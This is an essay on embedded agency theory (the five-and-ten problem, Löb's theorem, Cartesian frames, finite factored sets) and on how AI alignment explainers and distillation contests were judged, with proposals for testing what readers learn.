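In the card game, Alice draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Once she has drawn a low card, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws one, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. Under updateless decision theory, Alice follows the policy she would have chosen before the draw, so she keeps a low card hidden. This works as long as her earlier self could think of everything that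 might happen, which an agent smaller than its world cannot do.

The partial answer for delegation is a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction *f* of plans from a trusted source. Suppose the score is flawed and overrates the source's plans by *c* points on average. The chosen plan is then overrated by at most *c*/*f* on average, even if all the overrating is concentrated in the top fraction. With *c* = 1, picking from the top 10% gives a bound of 10 points, and picking from the top 1% gives a bound of 100. Someone who wants better plans will be tempted to keep reducing *f*, which weakens the guarantee.

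### Taking five dollars instead of ten

In the even simpler five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 or a $10 bill, and its goal is to get as much money as possible. Benya Fallenstein wrote it up in a technical note in 2013, and Demski and Garrabrant give a version with two short programs. The universe program pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent program has access to both programs' code and spends some time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take 5, I get *x*, and if I take 10, I get *y*". It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, and otherwise takes the $10.

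This looks safe because taking the $10 pays more, but the statement *P* poses a problem: "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0."

1. Suppose *P* has a proof that the agent's search will reach. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the $5.
2. The universe then pays 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10. In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the second half of *P* is true as well.
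4. Anyone who has the two programs can go through steps 1 to 3. They can therefore prove that if *P* is provable, it is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, *P* is then provable. With enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Surprisingly, Löb's theorem (1955) shows that we can prove any statement *P* for which we can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true". The proof uses a self-referential sentence *S*, "if *S* is provable, then *P* is true". Suppose *S* is provable. Then "*S* is provable" is also provable, and together these give a proof of *P*. By assumption, *P* is then true. We have shown that if *S* is provable, *P* is true, which is what *S* states. This proves *S*, so *S* is therefore provable, and *P* follows.

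The agent hasn't made a logical mistake, because it never takes the $10 and *P* is therefore true. A longer search wouldn't help, since it would only make the agent more certain to find the proof. Real programs can search for only a limited time, but that limit doesn't remove the difficulty by itself, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources.

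### Repairs

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that an agent that acts only if it proves *P* could never take the $10, because it would either take the $5 or search forever. Demski and Garrabrant's agent does stop searching and defaults to the $10, but the suspicion about the special treatment of *P* was justified. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by writing an agent that acts on proofs favouring the $5. A fairer agent would act on whichever proof it found first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, since the programs are so simple. But if somebody rewrites the universe program to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the misleading proof can be shorter, and the agent takes the $5 again.

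Another idea is to make the agent slightly unsure of what it will do. This avoids the division by zero that occurs when an agent calculates the expected result of an action it is certain not to take. But the estimate can still be misleading. Suppose the road to the right is worth 10 and the road to the left is worth 5, but the agent turns right only when a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, and then it crashes and gets nothing. It correctly calculates that right turns are worth 0 on average, so it keeps turning left.

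The agent could instead occasionally try each action at random and learn from the results. This works better, but an action can have different consequences as a rare exception than as a habit. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can predict how applicants will behave. A single random theft might be profitable because the interviewer couldn't foresee it. An applicant who learned from this that stealing is profitable would not get the job, because the interviewer would predict the stealing.

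One can write an agent that takes the $10. One reader proposed a solution in *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, and a reply explained that it works because the agent's proof system doesn't have the agent's own code. The reply said this brings back a Cartesian barrier, the clean separation between agent and world that Alexei has and Emmy lacks. It also suggested another rule, in which the agent works out the highest payoff it can prove each action guarantees, then takes the action with the highest guarantee. The agent can prove that taking the $10 bill yields at least 10, so it takes the bill. But this rule also leaves the proof system unable to predict the agent's choice.

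Demski and Garrabrant ask more generally how an agent that knows it will take the $10 can still think sensibly about taking the $5. People can do this, but we don't have a theory of how an agent should. When we compare different agents on the problem, we have already treated the agent as a replaceable part of the world, and Emmy has to do this from inside the world. Matolcsi thought that infra-Bayesian physicalism dissolves the five-and-ten problem, but he rejected that framework for other reasons. The unsolved part is still counterlogicals, since the agent has to reason about taking a bill that it provably won't take.

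### Teaching a question and teaching an answer

Readers have restated the five-and-ten problem, challenged a step of the argument and proposed repairs. This shows that the problem is well posed, whereas doing the same with a theory would be good evidence that the theory had content of its own. People can independently work out what the agent will do and agree that it should have taken the $10. They could have done so in 2013 too, so their agreement doesn't show that anyone has come closer to a solution. Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme example. Schoolchildren could understand it for more than three centuries before Andrew Wiles proved it, and teaching it to more of them would not have shown that a proof was near.

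An outsider who applies the argument from teachability should therefore check whether newcomers have learned a question or an answer. The difference is easy to miss with *Embedded Agency*, which describes Emmy's difficulties so vividly that readers can feel they understand agents better when they have only learned why the existing theory doesn't apply to her.

A defender could reply that posing a problem well is itself progress, and often it is. In 1971 the computer scientist Stephen Cook turned a vague question about why some searches are hard into the problem now called P versus NP. He also proved that a fast method for one logic puzzle would give a fast method for a huge class of other problems. Researchers knew much more after reading his paper, although nobody had answered the question.

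It is reasonable to count a new formulation as progress if it settles something that informed people could previously disagree about. It might refute a design that looked sound, or let people with rival approaches agree in advance on what would count as success. The five-and-ten problem meets this criterion because it is a counterexample to the natural idea that an agent can safely choose by proving what each action leads to. Someone who held that idea can check the counterexample in an afternoon.

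The sequence as a whole does less well. Demski and Garrabrant describe it as largely a "refactoring" of the problems in an earlier MIRI agenda, so earlier work deserves much of the credit for finding them. They also don't say what would count as a solution, beyond wanting to feel that they understand Emmy as well as they understand Alexei. That feeling is unreliable, and someone else might reach it sooner or not at all.

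"Embedded Agency" contributes, in part, the claim that its four groups of problems are aspects of a single problem. If so, progress on one group should help with others. Infra-Bayesianism offers a little evidence of this. It starts from non-realizability, a world-models problem, and also handles many Newcomb-like problems, which belong to decision theory. Nobody has shown a comparable benefit for delegation or subsystem alignment.

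### Cartesian frames and finite factored sets

Garrabrant later developed two mathematical frameworks. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* cites *Embedded Agency* on the problems with treating agent and environment as basic. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each choice the agent could make, a column for each way the environment could be, and a possible world in each cell. Many such tables can describe the same set of worlds. One might treat a whole company as the agent, while another treats its sales department as the agent and the rest of the company as part of the environment.

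Suppose the rows are "carry an umbrella" and "don't carry one", and the columns are rain and sun. The agent controls whether it has an umbrella, but it can't respond to the weather. If we add the rows "carry one only if it rains" and "carry one only if it is sunny", the agent can make its choice depend on the weather, and in Garrabrant's terms it can observe the rain.

The first theorem is that an agent cannot observe what it controls. If an agent that controls whether it has an umbrella could also observe whether it has one, it would need a row for the policy "if I have an umbrella, do what leaves me without one, and if I don't, do what gives me one". Any outcome of that row would contradict the policy. This neat result bears on agents that try to base their choices on knowledge of those same choices. But the most basic assumption of *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild,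 2021) is that the agent can freely choose from a set of actions. The theory makes the line between agent and world movable, but it doesn't explain how Emmy could work out her options when her choice is just another fact about the world. The theory uses the existing mathematics of Chu spaces, and the sequence supplied the motivation.

Finite factored sets came from the same puzzles. In MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), Garrabrant wrote that much of his research for several years had been an attempt to save the concept of time from the causal loops in decision theory. He discussed one such loop with Filan in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021). A Go player's prediction of what will follow a move influences the move, which influences what follows. If the prediction also depends on what follows, the causation is circular. Garrabrant suspected that such loops come from confusing an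 event with a rougher copy of it.

A factored set is a list of possibilities with some questions, called factors, such that every combination of answers picks out exactly one possibility. For the 32 strings of five bits, the factors could be "what is the first bit?", "what is the second bit?" and so on. Answering "do the first two bits match?" requires two of the factors. Answering "what is the first bit?" requires only one of those two, so in this theory the first bit comes earlier than the match. A rough description never requires more factors than a detailed description of the same thing, so it never comes later. The Go player's forecast, if it is a rough version of the outcome, can therefore come before the outcome without creating a loop.

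In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) proved a theorem that connects these definitions to statistics. Two questions are orthogonal if they have no factors in common, and a corresponding definition covers the case where the answer to a third question is already known. The theorem shows that this conditional orthogonality holds exactly when the answers are independent under every probability distribution that fits the factored set. Researchers can therefore use patterns in data to infer what came before what. This is an external result, but it helps with the question that Judea Pearl's work on causal inference addresses, not with how an agent should choose between two bills. Ramana Kumar reported in *finite factored sets lw transcript with running commentary* that he was formalizing the results in HOL, a proof-checking system, as he had done for Cartesian frames,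 which shows that someone other than Garrabrant could work with both theories in detail.

### Embedded agents in papers from 2025

Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, has since worked on embedded versions of it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied the most direct version, an agent that treats its own actions as part of the sequence it has to predict. Other researchers had "usually assumed (but not proven)" that this agent fails. Wyeth and Hutter considered a very easy environment, in which the agent outputs a bit and receives the same bit as its reward. They proved that for some sequences of actions the agent never reliably learns to predict the reward.

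They also found an unexpected remedy, which is to rescale the agent's probabilities for the next bit so that they add up to 1. The probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some of the programs the agent considers stop producing output. With rescaling, the agent learns every deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. The proof relies on the 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that Matolcsi had used in his discussion of the guessing game. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the original agent would ever choose one of the troublesome sequences. Their paper shows that an easily repeated claim can circulate for years before anyone checks exactly when it is true.

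Their introduction, like Demski and Garrabrant's sequence, compares AIXI to somebody playing a video game, but they don't cite the sequence. If the sequence influenced them at all, it was as motivation. The approach they rate most highly uses reflective oracles, which MIRI researchers had developed by 2015. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle, and answers randomly when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction.

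*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also uses reflective oracles. Hutter is one of the co-authors, most of whom work at Google. The agents predict their own actions along with the rest of the universe, so an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two identical agents each receive 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 5 and its partner 0. Standard game theory recommends defecting, because a defector receives more whatever the other agent does. But an agent that expects its copy to make the same choice expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents settle into policies that are best given their own beliefs, provided the true universe is among their hypotheses.

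Meulemans and colleagues satisfy this condition with reflective oracles, but Demski and Garrabrant had already pointed out that agents based on these need unlimited processing power, so the solution doesn't account for Emmy being small. Meulemans and colleagues cite the sequence as motivation, for the idea that an agent should model itself as part of its environment, and take their tools from the older work on AIXI and oracles.

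*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) focuses on agents being smaller than their world. It defines an agent as a finite piece of a larger computation, like a pattern of cells in the Game of Life, so the agent always has less capacity than its surroundings. The agent's goal, called interactivity, rewards behaviour that would be hard to predict without continuing to learn, so an agent that stops learning does badly. In the experiments, deep nonlinear networks struggled to sustain interactivity, while deep linear networks sustained more of it as they grew.

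This is unusually concrete for work on embedded agents, but the experiments measure continual learning, not whether an agent's goals are safe. Lewandowski and colleagues cite Demski and Garrabrant for the point that researchers usually leave embeddedness out of the problem, then build their own formalism. A donor who counted citations would count their paper as a success for the sequence, which would be fair if the donor wanted to know whether other people found the question worth working on. Even then, the sequence doesn't deserve all the credit, because Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had proposed a theory of agents inside their environment in 2012.

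It is also unclear how much present AI systems resemble Emmy. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents built on language models as Cartesian, because a learned core exchanges symbols with separate software written by engineers. This separation makes the agents easier to govern, so engineers may have good reason to keep it. Demski and Garrabrant expect the separation between agent and world to become a worse approximation as systems get smarter. That is plausible, but we can't infer from the five-and-ten problem how soon it will matter.

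Given all this, Matolcsi's advice to newcomers makes good sense. He suggested that they read the sequence, choose a problem they find important and try to develop their own framework before studying infra-Bayesianism. He expected most of them not to get far, but thought there was a real chance that someone would find a better approach. He regretted not having spent a few weeks on this himself. People who have tried to solve a problem are also less likely to be impressed by a theory that only restates it.

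## Contests, training programmes and what they measured

Matolcsi wanted newcomers to attempt a problem before studying anyone's theory, but the people who organized help for newcomers mostly had them explain somebody else's work. In December 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) was finishing a six-week trial of MATS, the mentoring programme in which Matolcsi later studied infra-Bayesianism. As a final task, each participant wrote a distillation and expansion of an existing piece of research, usually a forum post that their mentor, Evan Hubinger, had picked. SERI expected the task to produce 10 to 15 posts.

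### Wentworth asks for distillers

Four months later, John Wentworth's *Call For Distillers* proposed explaining as a job in its own right. Wentworth used his own work to show the need for it. After working out the rough mathematics connecting redundant information with information that survives at a distance, he took about two months to write it up. He wasn't happy with the explanation and still had no post that properly explained why the result was interesting.

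Wentworth described two kinds of distiller. An independent distiller works from other people's published work. Rob Miles does this in his YouTube videos, though for a more popular audience than Wentworth had in mind. An adjunct distiller works with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up their thinking, as Mark Xu had done with Hubinger and Paul Christiano. Wentworth thought the scarce skills in both roles were inventing examples while reading mathematics and finding the intuitive story at the core of an argument. Adjuncts also need to write quickly and not be perfectionists.

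An independent distiller's work is more informative for judging a theory than an adjunct's. An adjunct can ask the researcher what a definition is for, which probably makes the explainer better, but a public test has to exclude this private access. When an independent distiller succeeds, the published text must have contained enough to work from.

Several readers objected to treating explanation as separate from research. One pointed out that researchers also get confused by what they read and work their way out, but may not take the time to write up how they did it. Another reader, a mathematician, doubted that researchers themselves should be expected to explain less. Someone who studies a text closely enough to teach it may also discover that it is wrong, as Harwood and Gillen later did with natural latents.

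The reply to the first objection was that many people who want to do alignment research wouldn't be very effective at it, and might achieve more by explaining. A commenter under *Another call for EA distillers* (Hazell, 2022) suggested that distilling and research require very similar skills, so most people who would make good distillers become researchers, which brings more status. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because if the skills are nearly the same, few people can be poor at research but good at distilling. Some such people may exist, though, since Wentworth's list leaves out proving new theorems.

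Distillation does little for an academic career. Oderinwale notes that common measures of research impact, such as the h-index, were designed for traditional papers and don't suit explanatory work. One commenter on Wentworth's call had told an academic forum about a plan to rewrite a handbook chapter on ageing in livelier language, with full credit to its author, and several people there called it plagiarism.

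### A contest for students

EA UC Berkeley's *Calling for Student Submissions* followed within weeks, with a first prize of $2,500. EA UC Berkeley is a student group in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Entrants had to explain a difficult text on AI safety more clearly and add a new example or application. The second requirement was a good one, because it is hard to produce a new example by paraphrasing.

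The contest received 48 entries from 26 universities, not counting duplicates. Five people working in alignment judged it, with two marking each entry. They scored depth of understanding, clarity, concision, originality and accessibility, added an overall rating from 1 to 10, and could award unlimited extra points for anything exceptional that the other criteria missed. The announcement had also listed rigour as a criterion, but the organizer's later description of the rubric doesn't mention it. To correct for strict and lenient judges, the organizer divided each score by that judge's average, so a 50 from someone who averaged 40 counted as 1.25. Nineteen entries scored above both of their judges' averages, and 17 entrants shared $9,000. Adam Khoja won with an explanation of Wentworth's work on selection theorems, which concerns the kinds of agents that processes like evolution tend to produce.

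Dividing by the average doesn't help if both judges miss the same mistake. A commenter under the announcement worried that an entry might look good but contain subtle misunderstandings that only a specialist would notice. The organizer replied that at least one judge would work on alignment full time. This helps, but that judge may still not know the particular theory an entrant chose to explain. Readers as well prepared as Abram Demski, for example, had failed to understand infra-Bayesianism.

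The organizer mainly wanted to recruit computer science students and engage those who were already interested, with useful explainers only a potential benefit. The contest seems to have worked well as recruitment for 130 to 150 hours of work. Most of the Berkeley entrants had no earlier contact with the group, and after asking Wentworth for feedback, the organizer reported that the winner was at about the right level for MATS. That is a judgement of the writer's ability, and nobody measured whether students who read Khoja's explainer could do more with selection theorems than students who read Wentworth.

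### Courses that taught distilling

*Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022), by Jonas Hallgren and Callum McDougall, describes a planned six-week course for three to five groups of three or four people, each with a facilitator. Participants would spend two weeks forming a hypothesis about what makes a distillation helpful, three weeks understanding a text and writing about it, and the last week reviewing how their methods had worked. Hallgren and McDougall compared this to the scientific method, but the participants who formed the hypothesis would also judge the result, and their only feedback would come from other participants in the discussion sessions.

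A reader complained that the word "distillation" had been stretched to cover any conceptual research that somebody had tried to write clearly. The reply defined a distillation as work that reinterprets existing research in a new light. That definition is so broad that it would be hard to count the distillations a course had produced, let alone compare them.

That summer Wentworth gave distillers a role in the teams he taught at MATS. His *MATS Models* describes teams of three, with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who wrote up the team's work and drew ideas out of the theorist by asking for examples and restating what they had heard. In one exercise, a participant reads the abstract of an unfamiliar paper and invents a concrete example after every sentence, while a partner complains that the example is too vague. Wentworth found that practically nobody complained enough.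 He thought distilling ability was fairly easy to test for, since good writing with examples is a decent sign of it. He considered theoretical ability the hardest to recognize, especially because most aspiring theorists explain things badly.

Participants said they got a lot out of doing each workshop once, but Wentworth admitted that he had no idea whether the skills lasted. Later cohorts were graded more formally. In the winter of 2023–24, according to MATS, former participants gave the scholars' research plans a median grade of 76 out of 100, and audiences gave the presentations a median of 86. A high rating for a talk could mean that the audience learned a lot, or that they enjoyed it. AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site about AI risk, ran a distillation hackathon that offered practice, prizes and consideration for fellowships.

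### Too many practice pieces

Some people doubted early on that encouragement and money would be enough. *How to get people to produce more great exposition* (May 2022) argued that almost nobody knows how to produce good explanations reliably, so prizes would bring in many mediocre ones. It said mentoring might help, but is hard to scale, and mentors often can't say what makes their own explanations good. It favoured studying explanation as a science.

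Wentworth broadly agreed, and said that his call had taken little effort to write but hadn't addressed the main bottleneck. He was more optimistic about funders, who should find great explainers unusually easy to identify because their work is visible and readable. He thought the main danger was that readers would falsely believe they had understood, and that they could mostly avoid this by using what they had learned for something. None of the contests or courses included this sensible safeguard for readers. Another commenter said that most distillations on the forum, including many of the commenter's own, had been useful as a learning exercise but "completely useless for most other people".

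A later review comment under *Call For Distillers* came to a similar conclusion. The reviewer thought some of the results were great, but many seemed "kinda meh", and the word "distillation" in a title now made the reviewer flinch. Explaining something is a natural way to learn it, so beginners had published a lot of practice pieces, which made the good explainers harder to find. The reviewer didn't blame Wentworth, who had asked for people to work as distillers, not for the individual pieces that the contests produced. Olah and Carter count this kind of noise as research debt. If a field has ten good explainers and ten poor ones, a reader who picks one at random has an even chance of getting a good one. If beginners then add 40 poor ones, the chance falls to one in six.

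The reviewer had no data from readers either, only an impression. But that impression is more credible than a judge's score in one respect, because the reviewer had tried to use the explainers in ordinary reading.

### How to test readers

None of these programmes appears to have tested what readers learned, though commenters suggested ways to start. One proposed sitting next to someone from the intended audience and asking them to think aloud as they read. Another imagined a market in which testers reward the students who are best at a skill, and students reward the explanations that helped them most. The same commenter noted that people could cheat by bribing testers to set questions that suit a particular explanation. In 2025 Oderinwale was still urging projects to collect data on how long people spend with explanations and how much their comprehension improves, so that funders could see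 which ones work.

A proper test would be randomized, like a medical trial. The organizers would recruit people with the right mathematical background who had never studied the theory, and randomly assign each one to the original text or the explainer. Both groups would study for the same number of hours, then do exercises that appear in neither text. Someone other than the distiller would have to set the exercises, because otherwise the distiller could write the explainer to fit them.

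For infra-Bayesianism, an exercise might change the guessing game so that every bit whose position is a multiple of 3 or 5 is 0. What share of right guesses can an agent guarantee if Murphy foresees every guess? The answer is 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/15 = 7/15, or about 47%. If the agent can toss a coin that Murphy can't foresee, it also gets half of the remaining 8/15 right on average, which raises the answer to 11/15, or about 73%. A reader who has only learned that the agent "prepares for the worst" would struggle to answer either question.

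Exercises should also include cases that look as if they fit a definition but don't. *Exposition as science*, a follow-up by the same critic, sorts mathematical examples into four kinds: obvious examples, surprising examples, obvious non-examples and surprising non-examples. For prime numbers, 7 is an obvious example and 2 is a surprising one because it is even. The number 8 is an obvious non-example, and 91 is a surprising one because it looks prime but equals 7 × 13. The critic found that most textbooks mainly use obvious examples. Surprising cases make better test questions because readers cannot rely on resemblance to answer them.

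The markers shouldn't know which text a reader used. This is hard to hide, since distillers often change a theory's notation and readers will copy it in their answers. The organizers could state the exercises in ordinary language and ask for a number with a short justification.

A test comparing an explainer with the original text would have to include the people who give up. Suppose 64 people start the original, 44 abandon it, and the 20 who finish score 70% on average. Another 64 people read the explainer, and all of them finish, with an average of 60%. Comparing only the finishers makes the original look better, but only because its weaker readers have left. If those who gave up are given zero, the original's average falls to 22%. It would be fairer to ask them to attempt the exercises anyway than to give them zero.

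Researchers need about 64 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation at the usual 5% significance level. With ten readers in total, they could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about two standard deviations. Testing a theory that has ten specialists would therefore require readers from outside the field. These may not be hard to find, since 165 people filled in the Berkeley contest's interest form, although far fewer finished an entry. If each of 128 readers spent ten hours at $25 an hour, the test would cost $32,000, which is more than three times what the contest paid in prizes but a small part of a typical research grant.

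A year later, the organizers could ask both groups whether they had found an error in the theory or proved anything new with it. The counts would be too small to compare statistically, because even if the explainer doubled the chance from 5% to 10%, the expected result would be about three readers in one group and six in the other, a gap that could easily arise by luck. Each correction or extension would still be worth examining individually.

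The difference between the groups would be evidence about the two texts, and a large one might just mean that the original was badly written. An outsider who wants evidence about the theory should look at how well the better group did. If most of its members solve new problems correctly without help, the theory has content that doesn't depend on its authors, which is premise 1. No score on these exercises can show that the theory is relevant to its original problem.

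### When a model can write the explainer

AI models can now write a fluent explainer of almost any paper in minutes, with new examples, and solve many of the exercises someone might set on it. Under the 2022 rules, a student could enter a model's text and do well on clarity, concision and accessibility without understanding any of it. STOC requires author videos in response to a similar problem.

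A fluent text can be inaccurate, and Bhatt and Kollár would not vouch for the model-written expositions of the anonymous proof they posted. The old worry about subtle misunderstandings therefore applies to many more texts, few of which have an author who can explain what they meant.

The test on readers would also have to change. Participants should do the exercises under supervision, because otherwise a model might do them. In 2022 the critic distinguished teaching, where a knowledgeable person can respond to a student's confusion, from an explainer, which has to make everything clear in writing. Without an explainer, readers can now ask a model about the original text, so a distiller who wants to show that an explainer is worth having should compare it with the original plus a model.

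Researchers could also use models as test readers, giving a model only the explainer and checking whether it solves the exercises. They could repeat this hundreds of times for little money. If the model succeeds, the explainer's definitions are probably precise enough to determine the answers. But the model may have seen the original theory in training and filled the gaps from memory, so the test works best for new theories or with unfamiliar notation. A strong model may also do as well with a terrible text as with a good one, in which case its score doesn't show whether people can learn from the text.

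The table again uses invented numbers, to show how this could affect an outsider who starts with a 30% probability that a theory is a real advance. In this example, half of the theories that aren't real advances are fertile anyway, like chess as a theory of war, and the other half have too little content for anyone to extend.

| What happens | Chance if the advance is real | Chance if it is not | Probability of a real advance afterwards |
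|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers restate the theory | 60% | 30% | 46% |
| An AI model restates it | 99% | 98% | 30% |
| A newcomer extends it unaided | 40% | 20% | 46% |
| Someone extends it with AI | 95% | 47.5% | 46% |
| No newcomer extends it unaided | 60% | 80% | 24% |
| People try to extend it with AI, and nobody succeeds | 5% | 52.5% | 4% |

Restatement by a model provides almost no evidence, because a model can restate an empty theory almost as easily as a good one. An extension is as good evidence as before if somebody checks that it isn't trivial, but checking takes more work when models can produce small lemmas in bulk. The largest change is in the last row. Few people used to attempt an extension, so its absence meant little. When an attempt takes an afternoon and a model succeeds with nearly every theory that has definite content, a theory that nobody can extend looks much worse.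 An outsider would still need to know that competent people had tried, and people are least likely to publish failed attempts.

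## What a failed distillation reveals

A distillation has failed if capable readers still cannot use the theory afterwards, or cannot say what it achieved. It can fail because the theory is empty or because a good theory was badly explained, and the reader's experience is much the same either way. When someone publishes a failed attempt to learn or explain a theory, an outsider who wants to identify the cause has to find out whether another explainer does better, whether talking to the authors helps, and where the best-prepared readers get stuck.

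| Cause | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| An unskilled explainer | A second explainer with the same background succeeds with similar readers |
| Missing prerequisites | Readers stop at standard material, and those who have studied it get past |
| Authors who cannot see what readers lack | Authors expect far too many readers to succeed, and a short written answer gets readers moving again |
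| Know-how that nobody wrote down | People who work alongside an experienced user learn the theory, while people with only the texts don't |
| A theory still changing | The right answer to an exercise depends on the date of the text |
| An error in the theory | The best-prepared readers stop at the same step, and the authors cannot supply it |
| Fewer results than the formalism suggests | Experts explain the definitions fluently but cannot name an external result |

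More than one of these can be true at once, and curing one often exposes another.

In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter write that mediocre explanations are so normal that people take them for the best anyone can do. An outsider who assumes this about a failed distillation will blame the theory too soon. Looking for a second explainer makes sense, but the comparison is fair only if both had similar training and access to the theory's authors. If the second explainer spent months with them, that time may account for any improvement.

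Missing prerequisites are easier to check. When Abram Demski advertised for somebody to explain infra-Bayesianism, he listed topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis as the main mathematics involved. A tester could give readers a few standard problems from these subjects before they start. If the readers who solve them get no further with the theory than the others, their background isn't what stopped them. Some readers instead don't know what the theory is for. A mathematician who replied to Demski had given up on the existing posts, and thought it was unclear to people who didn't already know what the theory was about whether it was worth anyone's time.

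### Tunes that only the tapper can hear

Authors can leave out something so familiar to them that they don't notice it is missing. Elizabeth Newton demonstrated a simple version of this in her doctoral dissertation in psychology at Stanford. She had people tap out the rhythm of a well-known song, such as "Happy Birthday to You", while a listener tried to name it. The tappers predicted that listeners would recognize about half of the songs. The listeners recognized 3 out of 120, or 2.5%.

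The low score isn't very surprising, since tapping conveys a song's rhythm but none of its pitches. The more interesting result is that the tappers overestimated their success by a factor of 20, because they heard the melody in their heads and could not imagine hearing only the taps. More skilful tapping would hardly have helped the listeners, but telling them the song's title would have made the rhythm easy to follow.

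Authors with this problem can often fix their text by adding a sentence, once a reader tells them where it stops making sense. That sentence should also help the next reader, without another conversation. In *The “Curse of Knowledge,” or Why Intuition About Teaching Often Fails*, Wieman mentions the common complaint that university science teaching is poor because the staff care only about research. The curse of knowledge could make their teaching poor even if they cared about it a great deal.

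A song is much simpler than a theory, and authors can revise a text after reading comments, so there is no reason to expect the same factor of 20 for explainers. But a distiller could still copy Newton's design by asking the authors to predict how many readers will solve each exercise. Suppose they are roughly right about the first three exercises, but expect 80% to solve the fourth and only 10% do. The text probably leaves out something they take for granted between the third and fourth exercises. If they had correctly predicted 10%, they would already have known that the text was hard there, and the cause would be something other than an assumption they hadn't noticed.

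### A laser that nobody built from the papers

Some knowledge is harder to supply because the people who have it cannot put it into words. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

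In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He asked each one for the names of others, then looked for any he had missed by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checking research grant applications and searching for papers that cited the original articles. He found none. He interviewed members of all seven laboratories and later visited the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. He had an unusually clear test of whether somebody had learned the technique, because the laser either worked or didn't.

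Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Written material was plentiful, with about thirteen papers a quarter citing the original article. The laboratories that learned to build the laser did so through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff with a laboratory that had already succeeded. Collins mapped twelve such transfers, four of which involved somebody moving for a long period. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

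Some of the failure was deliberate. The early articles were mainly claims to have been first, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something but never enough for anyone else to do it. The British universities saw each other as competitors and were cautious with visitors. So the failure of written sources doesn't by itself show that the missing knowledge couldn't be written down.

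Failures after open visits are better evidence, and they were common. People with working lasers did not fully understand them, and one had four conflicting theories of how the device worked. A Canadian researcher realized only from experience that another laboratory's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people had thought insignificant. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not find out why the copy failed, and gave up.

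Teachers could also insist on things that didn't matter. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to machine electrodes this way couldn't do it. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins thought cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

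Readers of infra-Bayesianism may have had a similar experience. In a comment under Demski's advertisement, Kosoy doubted that the theory needed its update rule to get its guarantees, and said she thought good learning algorithms mattered more in practice. Her early work on those algorithms suggested that a much narrower class of beliefs might be enough. If so, some readers gave up on the theory because of generality they didn't need.

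The laser study applies less clearly to mathematics. Collins thought that all knowledge depends partly on rules nobody states. For example, a pupil who learns to solve equations already knows that *x* means the same in chalk as in print, although the teacher never mentions it. Collins still held a similar view in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), describing science as "more about learning a language or culture" than about passing on separate facts. But in 1974 he conceded that the laser was probably an unusually favourable case, and that theorists in other studies were not aware of learning much outside formal publications. He replied that people may not notice where they learned something, which is plausible but makes his claim hard to test. Thurston's remark that colleagues can explain in minutes what takes days to read gives his claim some support from within mathematics.

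For an outsider, the more important difference is that an alignment theory has no working device to visit. Everybody knew that a TEA laser was possible because the Canadians had one, so a failed copy counted against the people who made it. A newcomer who works with a theory's developers for six months and comes away convinced may have learned their skills or only adopted their opinions. Exercises that someone outside the group sets and marks could show which.

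### When the fault is in the theory

When a theory is still changing, a distillation can fail even though its writer understood the theory correctly at the time. Readers then find different definitions in different texts, and the theory's authors explain the differences by saying which text is older. This is normal for a young theory and counts against it only if the theory never settles. An outsider could check this by setting the same exercise a year apart and seeing whether the authors still give the same answer.

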